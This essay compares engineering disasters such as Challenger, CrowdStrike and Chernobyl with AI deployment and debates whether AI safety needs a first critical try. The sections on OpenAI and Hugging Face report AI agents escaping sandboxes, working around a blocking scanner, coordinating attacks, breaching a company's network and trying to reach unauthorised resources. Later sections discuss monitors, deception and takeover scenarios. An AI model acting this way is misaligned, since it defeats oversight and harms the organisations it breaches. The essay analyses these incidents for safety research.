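John Downer, the sociologist who studied bird-strike tests, considers slow change in jetliner design essential to the safety record, according to a review quoted in *How to De-Bollocks Cryptography?* (Chkoreff, 2024). Manufacturers have built variations on the same aircraft for 70 years, so a lesson from one model usually applies to the next. If that is right, an industry that replaces its designs every few months will learn less from each accident, however well it investigates.

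### O-ring damage before Challenger

Watching a system in use helps only if people act on what they see. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Its two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. Hot gas escaped through one joint and burned towards the main fuel tank.

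The designers had not expected gas to damage the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. A laboratory test showed that a ring could still seal after losing 0.095 inches, so NASA did not treat such damage as a reason to stop flying.

That test measured how much rubber a ring could lose, not whether a cold, stiff ring would spring back fast enough when the joint flexed at ignition. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, tested this in 1985 by squeezing a ring between metal plates and then moving the plates slightly apart. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

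The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. No joint on an earlier flight had been colder than 53°F (12°C), and the presidential commission on the accident later estimated that the joint that failed was at about 28°F (−2°C). But gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and the flights with damage showed no obvious pattern between 53°F and 75°F. NASA's managers challenged the recommendation, Thiokol's managers withdrew it, and the launch went ahead.

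The pattern becomes clear if the flights without damage are included, as the commission pointed out:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about one in 300. Calculating this required no new tests, only adding the flights without damage to the chart.

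The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". The first damaged ring departed from the design, but engineers analysed it and judged it acceptable. From then on, they compared new damage with earlier damage instead of with the design. Every safe landing seemed to confirm their judgement. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, but by the rule of three, 24 safe flights rule out only a loss rate above about one in eight.

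Kroll and colleagues note that a few engineers had warned repeatedly about launching in the cold, but pressure at both Thiokol and NASA overrode their warnings. They conclude that an organisation must not only permit dissent but also agree beforehand which concerns will stop a launch. NASA had placed a formal launch restriction on the joint in July 1985, but waived it for every flight that followed.

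### Why CrowdStrike's update passed its checks

Challenger's managers had years of warnings, but CrowdStrike, an American security company, had no time to react to any when it released a faulty update on 19 July 2024. Its program Falcon runs deep inside Windows, where a crash stops the whole computer, and the company regularly sends it new descriptions of suspicious activity to look for. Microsoft estimated that the July update crashed about 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could not start properly and people had to repair them by hand. Kroll and colleagues describe a general breakdown in transport networks and financial markets.

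CrowdStrike's own review explains how the update got through:

- The format for this type of update had 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20.
- Earlier updates, and the tests of the format, accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to look for it.
- An automatic validator checked the July update against the format, wrongly assumed that the program would supply all 21 values, and passed it.
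- The July update was the first to require a particular value in the 21st field. The program looked for a value that was not there and crashed Windows.

Loading the update on a single test computer would have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike relied instead on the validator and the success of earlier updates in the same format. It already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind, but it sent these smaller updates to everyone at once.

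In a staged release, a developer gives a new system or update to a few users first and widens access only if no harm appears. If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty update to one in 1,000 of the affected computers, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and the company would have known about the fault within minutes. Staging delays updates that help customers detect new attacks, but the first stage could have lasted only an hour. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages.

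### What a first stage can miss

CrowdStrike's fault was easy to catch because it struck nearly every computer immediately. Suppose a company gives an AI model to 10,000 people first, and each of them asks it to do ten tasks. The first stage then covers 100,000 tasks:

| Failure rate per task | Failures expected in the first stage | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | Almost certain |
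| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |

If the full release covers a billion tasks a day, a failure rate of one in a million produces 1,000 failures a day, yet the first stage would have produced no failures nine times out of ten. A larger or longer first stage would be more likely to reveal the problem. The table also assumes that someone recognises each failure, which may not happen if the model gives bad advice that sounds reasonable.

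The first users may also differ from later ones. A company's own staff, for example, seldom want to misuse its product. Some faults take months to do visible harm, as lead in petrol did, and others appear only when many copies run at once. A staged release therefore mainly protects against failures that are fairly common and appear quickly. These include a great many ordinary software faults, so the practice is worth the small effort it takes.

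### Iterative deployment at OpenAI

Iterative deployment means releasing successive AI systems to real users, partly to learn from what goes wrong. OpenAI at first withheld its 2019 model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It now argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, provided each is only somewhat more capable than the last. Gradual release also gives the public time to adapt. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the company's leaders compare this to how societies made driving safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, without stopping people from driving.

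AI companies have some advantages over airlines here. They can correct a model for all users at once and keep a record of everything it writes and does. But they change their designs much faster. OpenAI acknowledges that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are useful but not definitive for later ones. Downer makes a similar point about jetliners.

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI published its account of the long-running model whose failures its evaluations had missed. In one case, staff told the model to report the results of a programming contest only on the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's own instructions to post results on a public website, and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. Earlier models had given up at such barriers.

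In another case, the model tried to see other participants' private solutions and deliberately worked around a scanner that had blocked it. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a safeguard that checked one action at a time was likely to miss their combined effect.

After pausing access and turning the failures into new evaluations, OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which the model had been doing badly. It also built a monitor that follows the whole task and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It concluded that developers can't anticipate everything in a fixed set of evaluations,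 so they also need limited release, close monitoring and the ability to pause.

Iterative deployment worked as intended here. A small group of users encountered the failures, and OpenAI noticed them and kept access limited until it had made changes. The evidence that the changes worked is weaker, because OpenAI replayed only a few cases and several weeks is a short time to look for rare failures.

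The low-severity cases also deserve a second look. In one, the model tried to shut down every process it was allowed to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. In another, it tried without good reason to reach other employees' computing resources, and failed. Like a partly burned O-ring, these attempts did no damage. A developer that grades incidents only by their results will assign low severity to the near misses it could learn most from.

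The new monitor depends partly on people. When it stops a task, it alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. Kroll and colleagues warn that people who back up automation tend to become complacent, and cite the Uber test car that killed a woman in 2018 while a safety driver was at the wheel. OpenAI has been reducing unnecessary interruptions, which should help users take the remaining ones seriously, as long as it does not also remove warranted alarms.

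Withdrawing a model does not always undo what it did. OpenAI quickly took down the contest entry, but other participants had already seen it. The idea that spread in this case was useful, and six later record-breaking entries cite the withdrawn entry.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the agents had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but that there was no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. The company did not know who was responsible and had informed the police. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

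OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could hack, in an evaluation that was supposed to keep them cut off from the internet. The models got online and attacked Hugging Face, which they inferred might hold the test answers. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board the models were using to communicate, and that 700 joined the attack. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had also used four accounts on other companies' services.

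OpenAI switched off the safeguards it had built after its long-running model misbehaved. The company says it did this to measure the models' full ability, and that it had also trained or configured them to refuse fewer hacking requests. Developers have good reason to test this way, because a model that refuses to hack during a test may look harmless, which could lead them to choose safeguards that are too weak.

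The riskiest use of a model may come before any release. Nobody was hurt when a Comet cabin cracked during a test in a water tank, but an evaluation of a capable agent is harmless only while the enclosure contains the agent. The developer therefore has to test the enclosure first and watch the evaluation as closely as it would watch a release. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion and promised stronger isolation and monitoring during tests.

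A technical report OpenAI later published lists two earlier signs of trouble, both involving a server that supplied software in its evaluation system. In May, agents used the server in unexpected ways to communicate with one another. In early July, they compromised it and caused an outage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped through a different weakness in the same server.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state's attorney general alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping, and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The complaint also cites more than 80 occasions when OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK's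 *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks and that no court has ruled on the claims.

Whether this was another case of normalised deviance depends on how people at OpenAI interpreted the events in May and early July. If they treated an outage as a maintenance problem and carried on, the case closely resembles that of the O-rings. If they understood the danger but their repair was inadequate, it is more like the switch that AECL replaced after the Hamilton overdose.

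### Who investigates, and who hears about it

OpenAI did let outsiders examine the incident. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could remove material from the report, but the investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

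This was far more access than outsiders usually get, but the company under investigation granted it and set its terms. The NTSB, by contrast, has a legal right to evidence and decides for itself what to publish. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. These would examine whether particular training runs taught the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would remove it. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests a quicker, narrower one first.

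*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits by independent experts with access to confidential information, plus a review after every serious incident or major release. Each audit would state the conditions under which its conclusions hold and would expire when those conditions change, because a new version of a model can make an old finding misleading within weeks.

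Outsiders can't investigate an incident until they hear about it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Information Age reported that the government did not learn of it until September. In July an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. The delays are the more worrying part of both cases, because while nobody outside the company knows about an incident, other companies cannot check for the same fault and the organisations affected cannot protect themselves.

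California already has a reporting law, SB 53, but it did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. A state official told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The law covers several kinds of incident, including those in which a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law can also apply when a model deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

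Aviation sets its threshold much lower. Boeing lists 36 jet accidents in 2025, many of them tail strikes, in which the rear of the aircraft scrapes the runway. At least 21 of the 36 injured nobody, so a rule that required an injury would have left out more than half of that year's accidents.

The reports also differ in what they contain and who can read them. A Californian report must include a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model, according to Counsel Stack. Large developers have 15 days to file one, or less if people are in imminent danger. The state may share reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, 2025). But companies submit them confidentially, and the law does not give the public full visibility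 (CalMatters, 2025). AI developers have no right to see what went wrong at a competitor, whereas an airline's engineers can read the full report on another airline's crash.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens large developers' reporting deadline to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, The Paypers reported in November. Faster reporting would have helped in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases only if the law counted them as incidents and the companies had detected them in time. The commentator Goryachev writes that after the break-in, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen its law, arguing that the public should not have to rely on a company to find its own failures.

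There are reasons to keep some information about incidents secret. A report that explains how agents broke out of an enclosure could help criminals, and a company that expects every report to appear in a lawsuit may not look as hard for incidents. Aviation deals with the second problem partly by protecting people who report their own mistakes. California could keep reports of near misses confidential and publish findings about their causes, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

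### Are the missing lessons organisational?

Kroll and colleagues argue that the lessons AI developers most need are about organisations. They find that people inside the organisation often knew about the hazard before a disaster, but schedules, incentives and a dislike of bad news kept anyone from acting on it. One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a test showing that a rise in interest rates could badly hurt the bank, and responded by changing assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank collapsed.

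They see the same conditions at AI companies, which reward growth and race to release products. They do not accept surprising behaviour as evidence that AI is a special case, because such behaviour is common in any complex system that people understand poorly.

Much of what happened in 2026 fits this account. People at OpenAI decided to run the hacking evaluation without the new safeguards, to rely on that particular enclosure, and to continue after the earlier incidents. A different organisation could have decided otherwise without needing any scientific advance.

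One weakness of this argument is that Kroll and colleagues study disasters, and investigators can find ignored warnings before almost any disaster. Large organisations receive many warnings, and most of the ones they set aside are not followed by an accident. To show how much difference good organisation makes, researchers would also have to study projects that had similar faults but no accident. For example, the same organisation managed 24 shuttle flights with a joint that could have failed on any of them.

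Researchers who think the technical problem is new point out that AI agents can look for ways past their engineers' precautions, unlike the parts that failed in older cases, such as O-rings. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour doing this, and the agents that reached Hugging Face worked together. Computer security offers some precedent, since human attackers also search for weaknesses, but a company does not usually build its attackers or depend on them for its research. Better management could have kept the AI agents in a more secure environment, but nobody yet has a reliable way to train agents that do not try to escape.

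So organisational reform is necessary for AI safety, and the evidence for it is good, but it is unlikely to be enough. Kroll and colleagues set aside disasters that hypothetical future AI might cause, and the case that AI poses a new technical problem is strongest for those disasters. Their advice for present systems is practical, and companies can follow it without first settling whether the problem is new.

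Their best positive example comes from the software industry. Large internet companies change their services constantly while keeping them running, and some use an "error budget" to balance change against reliability. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9 per cent of the time, the service can fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Engineers may release new features as long as some of those minutes remain. When they run out, releases stop until the service is reliable again. Managers can override the rule, but they have to explain why afterwards.

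An AI company could set a similar budget for agents that act without permission, deciding before a release how many such actions would make it end the release. OpenAI would then have had a fixed rule for judging the events of May and early July, whatever the pressure to continue. The budget has to count attempts as well as damage, or the company will repeat NASA's mistake with the O-rings. It also suits only failures that the company and the public can withstand more than once.

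## Find out whether any step must work the first time

A company can use an error budget only for failures that leave it able to carry on, and some failures do not. A first critical try is the first use of a system in conditions where failure would prevent any further attempt.

Suppose a team has a 50 per cent chance of success each time it attempts something, and learns nothing when it fails. With five attempts, it has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real teams learn from failure, so retries help them even more. Retries also make weak tests tolerable, because the team can repair the faults its tests missed once those faults turn up in use. When there is only one attempt, the team has to rely on its tests to predict how the system will behave in conditions that nobody has tried.

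Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that very capable AI will require a step that must work the first time. They compare this to launching space probes and running nuclear reactors. Official records of three of these cases partly support the comparison, but show that some of its details are wrong.

### The command that silenced Viking 1

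Viking 1 landed on Mars on 20 July 1976. Engineers could change its software by radio, and it kept working for more than six years. According to JPL's *Viking Orbiter 1 Mission Concluded* (1980), its program would have kept it going until December 1994. But NASA reports that a faulty command from Earth cut off communication on 11 November 1982.

In Yudkowsky's more detailed account, the engineers wanted to change how the lander managed its ageing battery, and accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing its antenna. With the antenna pointing the wrong way, the lander could not receive a correction. He also writes that the antenna should have pointed at the Viking orbiter, but JPL had ended the orbiter's mission two years earlier.

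JPL's engineers spent months sending commands based on studies of what might have gone wrong, but they never regained contact. Their last hope was a program that was meant to make the lander transmit by itself, starting on 5 May 1983, according to JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983).

The radio link let engineers on Earth correct the lander, but any correction could also break the link. A routine update in the seventh year of a successful mission was the step that had to work. An AI company takes a similar risk if it lets AI agents maintain the systems it would use to monitor the agents or switch them off.

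### Fourteen minutes without data from Mars Observer

NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992. On 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, the spacecraft began to pressurise its fuel tanks. This involved firing small explosive charges to open valves. Engineers thought there was a slight chance that the shock would damage the radio transmitter, so they had programmed the spacecraft to switch it off for ten minutes. The transmitter would need four more minutes to warm up, so they expected a silence of 14 minutes, but they never heard from the spacecraft again.

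The investigators had no wreckage and no data from those minutes. NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) describes how they examined about 60 possible failures and eliminated most of them. They considered this sequence the most probable:

- During the 11-month journey, a little of the oxidiser, the chemical that makes the fuel burn, seeped through the valves that should have held it back. It condensed in cold pipes.
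- When the valves opened, high-pressure helium pushed the oxidiser into a pipe that contained fuel.
- The two chemicals ignite on contact. The pipe burst, and the escaping gas set the spacecraft spinning while fuel sprayed over its electronics.

Tests on identical valves suggested that one or two grams could have leaked even if the valves were working normally. Burning about a fiftieth of a gram could have heated a centimetre of the pipe by 500°C, and titanium that hot has almost no strength. But when researchers mixed the chemicals in similar pipes, most tests produced no surge in pressure. The board called its explanation supported but not proven, and could not rule out three others. The engine was not due to fire for another 68 hours, although Yudkowsky writes that the explosion came when it restarted.

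The spacecraft seemed healthy for the whole journey, but if the board is right, the leak was growing all that time without showing up in the data. The design came from military weather satellites that orbit the Earth, and the board thought the project had relied on it too much, much as Ariane 5's engineers relied on Ariane 4. The journey to Mars gave a slow leak time to become dangerous. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reports that the team left the tanks unpressurised until Mars because it expected to need no major manoeuvre on the way.

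A failed attempt can help the next mission only if it leaves some evidence. The board wanted future spacecraft to send data during critical events. Six years later NASA lost Mars Polar Lander, which sent no data during its descent either.

### A known flaw at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test of whether a turbine that was slowing down could still power the cooling pumps. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) revised the first official explanation, which had blamed the operators almost entirely, and put more weight on two features of the reactor's design.

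One flaw was that the reaction could speed up when cooling water turned to steam, and the extra heat then made more steam. The other was in the control rods, which operators lowered into the reactor to slow it down. Each rod had a section that absorbed neutrons, the particles that keep the reaction going, and a length of graphite below that section. If a rod started from its highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the lower part of its channel, which sped up the reaction there. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in, so in some conditions the emergency shutdown could briefly increase the reactor's power.

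Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered this in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but did not make them. Apparently many people believed that the dangerous conditions "would never occur".

The test at Chernobyl produced them in almost every detail. The operators could not get the reactor to the planned power of 700 megawatts, so they changed the plan on the spot and began at 200, with nearly all the rods withdrawn. A rule required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the reactor. The computer that calculated this number was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the rule dated from an accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975, but staff at Chernobyl had not been given the main reason for it and thought its purpose was to help them spread power evenly through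 the reactor.

When the operators shut the reactor down, the control rods probably helped destroy it, although the IAEA's experts could not be certain what started the power surge.

People had seen this fault beforehand, unlike the one on Mars Observer. Testing and fixing a system depends on early, survivable warnings like the discovery at Ignalina, but the industry wasted this one. The case supports both those who expect warnings before an AI disaster and those who doubt that anyone will act on them.

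All three machines were lost, and the Chernobyl accident also killed people, but other engineers could still learn from the failures. NASA sent more spacecraft to Mars, and the Soviet authorities modified their remaining reactors of the same type. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a failure that would leave nobody to learn from it.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is Yudkowsky and Soares's book about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, sets out their argument, which has roughly these steps:

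1. Developers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to overpower people, because until then its misbehaviour is not fatal to everyone.
2. If development continues, some AI or group of AIs will eventually be strong enough.
3. From then on it must choose not to overpower people, although it could.
4. Its situation will differ from the tests in the way that matters most. The earlier AI had no realistic chance of taking over, and the later one does.
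5. Any claim that its good behaviour will carry over depends on a theory of how an AI's mind changes between the two situations. Nobody can fully test that theory without creating the dangerous situation.
6. Theories about how a complicated system will behave in new conditions are often wrong at first, and here there would be no second attempt.

They compare this to choosing a dictator. You could make your co-worker Bob the pretend dictator of a small town and see whether he abuses his position. But Bob knows the townspeople are watching and can throw him out, so his good behaviour there is poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

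A developer could instead trick a weak AI into believing it had a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for the trick differs from one capable enough to find a real opportunity and understand it in detail. Evaluation awareness is a problem here too, since the AI may recognize the test. But even if a weak AI is completely fooled and behaves well, someone still has to argue that a much stronger one will do the same.

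They also point out that a theory can succeed for centuries and then fail outside the range where it was tested. Newton's mechanics predicts the motion of planets and cannonballs extremely well, but relying on it would ruin a delivery to another star at close to the speed of light. One of the few early signs that the theory was incomplete was a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A regulator who blocked the delivery because of that discrepancy would have been right, though most physicists would have found the decision absurd.

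In an earlier version of the argument, a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky adds that some problems may appear only in very capable systems. One of them is an AI that deliberately looks better behaved than it is. If that problem is typical in how early it appears, about half of the others will first appear after it, when the AI may already be hiding them. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could deliberately produce such problems early to study them, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them accurately in weaker systems, and find solutions that still worked in stronger ones.

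The argument depends most on its second and fifth steps. The second assumes that continued development will produce an AI strong enough to overpower people, but perhaps people could avoid building one. The fifth is certainly true of a complete test, but partial tests may provide a lot of evidence about how well behaviour carries over.

### Does earlier experience teach enough?

In 2026 Yudkowsky wrote that researchers can learn something from experiments on weaker AI, though critics have often taken him to mean that they can't. He compared this to Mars Observer. NASA learned a great deal about building it from earlier probes, and it would have failed sooner without them, but NASA did not learn enough to keep it from failing. He also denied ever having proposed to make AI safe through mathematics alone.

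Suppose a developer's tests go perfectly, and the developer is 90 per cent sure that good behaviour in the tests will carry over to the critical conditions. Suppose also that if it doesn't, there is an even chance of disaster. The risk of disaster is then 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. More tests of the same kind would not reduce it, because the developer's doubt is about whether the tests apply to the critical conditions. Across ten such steps with independent risks, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40 per cent.

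Yudkowsky would put the developer's confidence far below 90 per cent. Paul Christiano, another researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), thinks that people can raise it before the critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but expects them to learn a lot beforehand through ordinary trial and error. He gives several reasons:

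- Researchers already have small working examples of alignment failures to experiment on.
- They can study deception before an AI is good at it. If they solve it, they can then observe the problems it would have hidden.
- Developers train AI continuously as its abilities grow, so they never have to carry its good behaviour across one enormous gap.
- AI should become useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

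Sam Marks, who also works on AI safety, made a similar objection. He thought that talk of a first critical try understated the value of non-critical tries, and that AI systems might attempt to deceive people before they were competent at it.

Christiano's overall view is still worrying. He thinks a company could build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure would not force anyone to solve it in time. He expects the step from weak to very strong AI to take years at most, and possibly months. He thinks having only one critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, which have to hold back voluntarily, but not much harder scientifically. In the discussion that followed, he put the risk of people losing control of the future through AI at about 20 per cent, which is far below Yudkowsky's estimate but much more than any aviation regulator would accept.

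Several readers of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay objected that his historical cases cannot settle the dispute. Both sides agree that something carries over from weaker to stronger AI but disagree about how much, and we cannot work that out from facts about a leaking valve. One reader added that having only one attempt does not by itself make failure likely, since each side in a war may get only one chance and one of them usually wins.

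This objection is sound. The cases show that careful engineers with good theories can still fail on a first attempt, so experience with earlier systems does not guarantee success. But Yudkowsky chose the cases because they failed, so they do not show how often first attempts fail. To estimate that, we would also need to look at first attempts that worked.

### First attempts that worked

NASA had never tried to land on Mars before the Viking missions, and both Viking landers arrived safely. Viking 1 went into orbit before landing, and its pictures showed that the planned landing site was too rough, so the team chose another.

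In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the Moon landing as an example. He thinks people usually manage such tasks by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Before Apollo 11 landed in 1969, NASA had put robotic landers on the Moon, which showed that the surface would bear a lander's weight. Apollo 8 took a crew around the Moon, Apollo 9 tested the lander in orbit around the Earth, and Apollo 10 flew it to about 15 kilometres above the Moon's surface. The final descent was almost the only part left to do for the first time, and the astronauts could abandon it for most of the way down.

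The theory behind these flights was also well tested. Newton's mechanics fails near the speed of light, but a spacecraft on its way to the Moon travels far slower than that, so engineers knew they were inside the range where the theory works. The spacecraft carried spare fuel in case the engineers' estimates were somewhat wrong.

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Nobody could check this by experiment without taking the risk. They calculated that the heat would escape too fast for the fire to sustain itself, and they were right. But in 1954, American weapon designers expected a Pacific test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tonnes, because a form of lithium they had thought nearly inert took part in the reaction. Fallout made islanders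 and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill.

In the successful cases, engineers had a theory they had tested in the relevant range, a margin for error and good knowledge of the surroundings. AI developers can rehearse more often than NASA could, but they have much less of all three. Nobody can yet calculate how a model's behaviour will change as it becomes more capable, so nobody can say how large a margin would be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed the first time, but think AI developers lack the understanding that made those successes possible.

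### Could people avoid the critical try?

Carlsmith looks more closely at the assumption that some AI will one day be able to overpower everyone. He calls this ability a decisive strategic advantage and distinguishes four kinds.

| Kind of advantage | What it means | How hard Carlsmith thinks it is to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Possible to avoid if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with any single AI |
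| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over by working together | Harder, because people will probably rely on some AIs to keep others in check |
| Short-term correlation | AIs could disempower people by all seeking power within a short period, without any agreement | Harder still, because stopping them from communicating does not prevent it |
| Long-term correlation | The same could happen over a long period | Easier than over a short period, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

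Separate AIs might seek power at about the same time because a war or disaster gave them all an opening, or because one started and the others saw a chance.

If no single AI ever had such an advantage, people could study and correct an AI's failure like any ordinary failure. Carlsmith thinks this is worth working towards. But the obvious way to restrain a very capable AI is to use other capable AIs, and people would then depend on those AIs not joining it. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a scheme in which AIs police one another would itself have to work the first time.

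A scheme that people switch on only when everything depends on it must work the first time. But people can build up some safeguards gradually, such as better computer security and limits on how AI agents communicate, and these would be useful against weaker systems too. Each year of use would give some evidence about how well they work, though never about how well they would work against the strongest AI they might face.

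Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes something similar for early AI systems as capable as people, on the premise that developers may be able to catch and fix misaligned models even if they cannot reliably avoid making them. The safeguards would work like the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Like Viking's radio link, they would make many failures recoverable as long as they were not damaged themselves, but a capable AI might try to remove them.

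### Is AI progress continuous, and would that help?

OpenAI now describes the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work, as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It gives this as its reason for iterative deployment. It once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden break from everything before it. In that case, developers would have been able to practise only by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous.

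If this is right, the gap between the last safe test and the first dangerous use could be fairly small, but a small step could still cross an important threshold. On the Millennium Bridge, a few extra walkers were enough to start the violent sway. The Patriot's clock error grew smoothly, but the correction arrived too late. Smooth growth helps only if people can see which quantity matters, know roughly where the limit is, and have time to stop.

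MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, by a researcher who does not speak for the whole institute, makes a related criticism. Forecasters usually call progress "continuous" when it follows the trend of past data, and that trend can be very fast. OpenAI also predicts that the world after AGI will probably differ more from today's than today's does from the 1500s. The researcher thinks OpenAI cannot expect that much change in a few years and also call the process gradual. This slightly overstates the prediction, since OpenAI predicts only that the transformation will begin within a few years and does not say how long it will take. But OpenAI also does not say how slow progress must be for its method to work, which it needs to do to support its argument.

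The researcher also argues against OpenAI's hope that more capable AI will help to solve alignment. An AI able to solve the problem may already be able to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows which ability will come first or how far apart they will be. Christiano expects the useful ability to come first. So far neither side has a measurement of either threshold.

Finally, the researcher argues that a company that thinks its product might cause human extinction must show that it will not. Uncertainty would then be a reason to wait, whereas OpenAI treats it as a reason to learn by deploying. MIRI has the better argument about irreversible steps, because waiting too long delays some of the benefits of AI, while going ahead wrongly may lose everything. But this argument does not establish which steps are irreversible, and most of OpenAI's releases so far have not been. OpenAI also says it may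 restrict or withhold a system if its risks outweigh its benefits.

In a 2021 conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to test the two views of progress against new results as they came in. In October, Yudkowsky counted one result as slight evidence for Christiano's view. In November, he thought that another, an AI called EfficientZero that learned Atari games from very little practice, would refute that view for some of the most advanced systems if the reports were true. Whether progress is continuous is hard to settle when evidence for both sides can appear within one autumn.

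### What would change each side's mind?

The two sides agree that some failures would be final and that researchers can learn something from earlier experiments. They disagree about how different the critical conditions will be, whether smaller failures will come first, and whether anyone will have time to act on them. Researchers can collect evidence on all three questions now.

| Question | Evidence for relying on earlier tries | Evidence against |
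|---|---|---|
| How different are the critical conditions? | Researchers predict how each new model will behave before testing it, and stay right through several large gains in ability | Safety measures that worked on one model keep failing on the next |
| Do smaller failures come first? | Weak models make clumsy attempts at whatever stronger ones later do well | A new method reveals that a strong model has been hiding a serious fault that weaker ones never showed |
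| Is there time to act? | Developers understand and repair each failure before they build a much more capable model | The next model arrives while they are still investigating |

The evidence so far supports Christiano and Marks on smaller failures. Models too weak to take over the world have blackmailed fictional executives and escaped from sandboxes, and researchers have caught them. This can't show that every dangerous behaviour will give an early warning, because researchers would have missed any that were well hidden.

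The evidence that more time would help is less encouraging. OpenAI had two warnings about the same server before its agents escaped through it and broke into Hugging Face. As at Chernobyl, people had a warning but did not make the necessary repair. Slower development would give people more time to act, but it would not ensure that they did.

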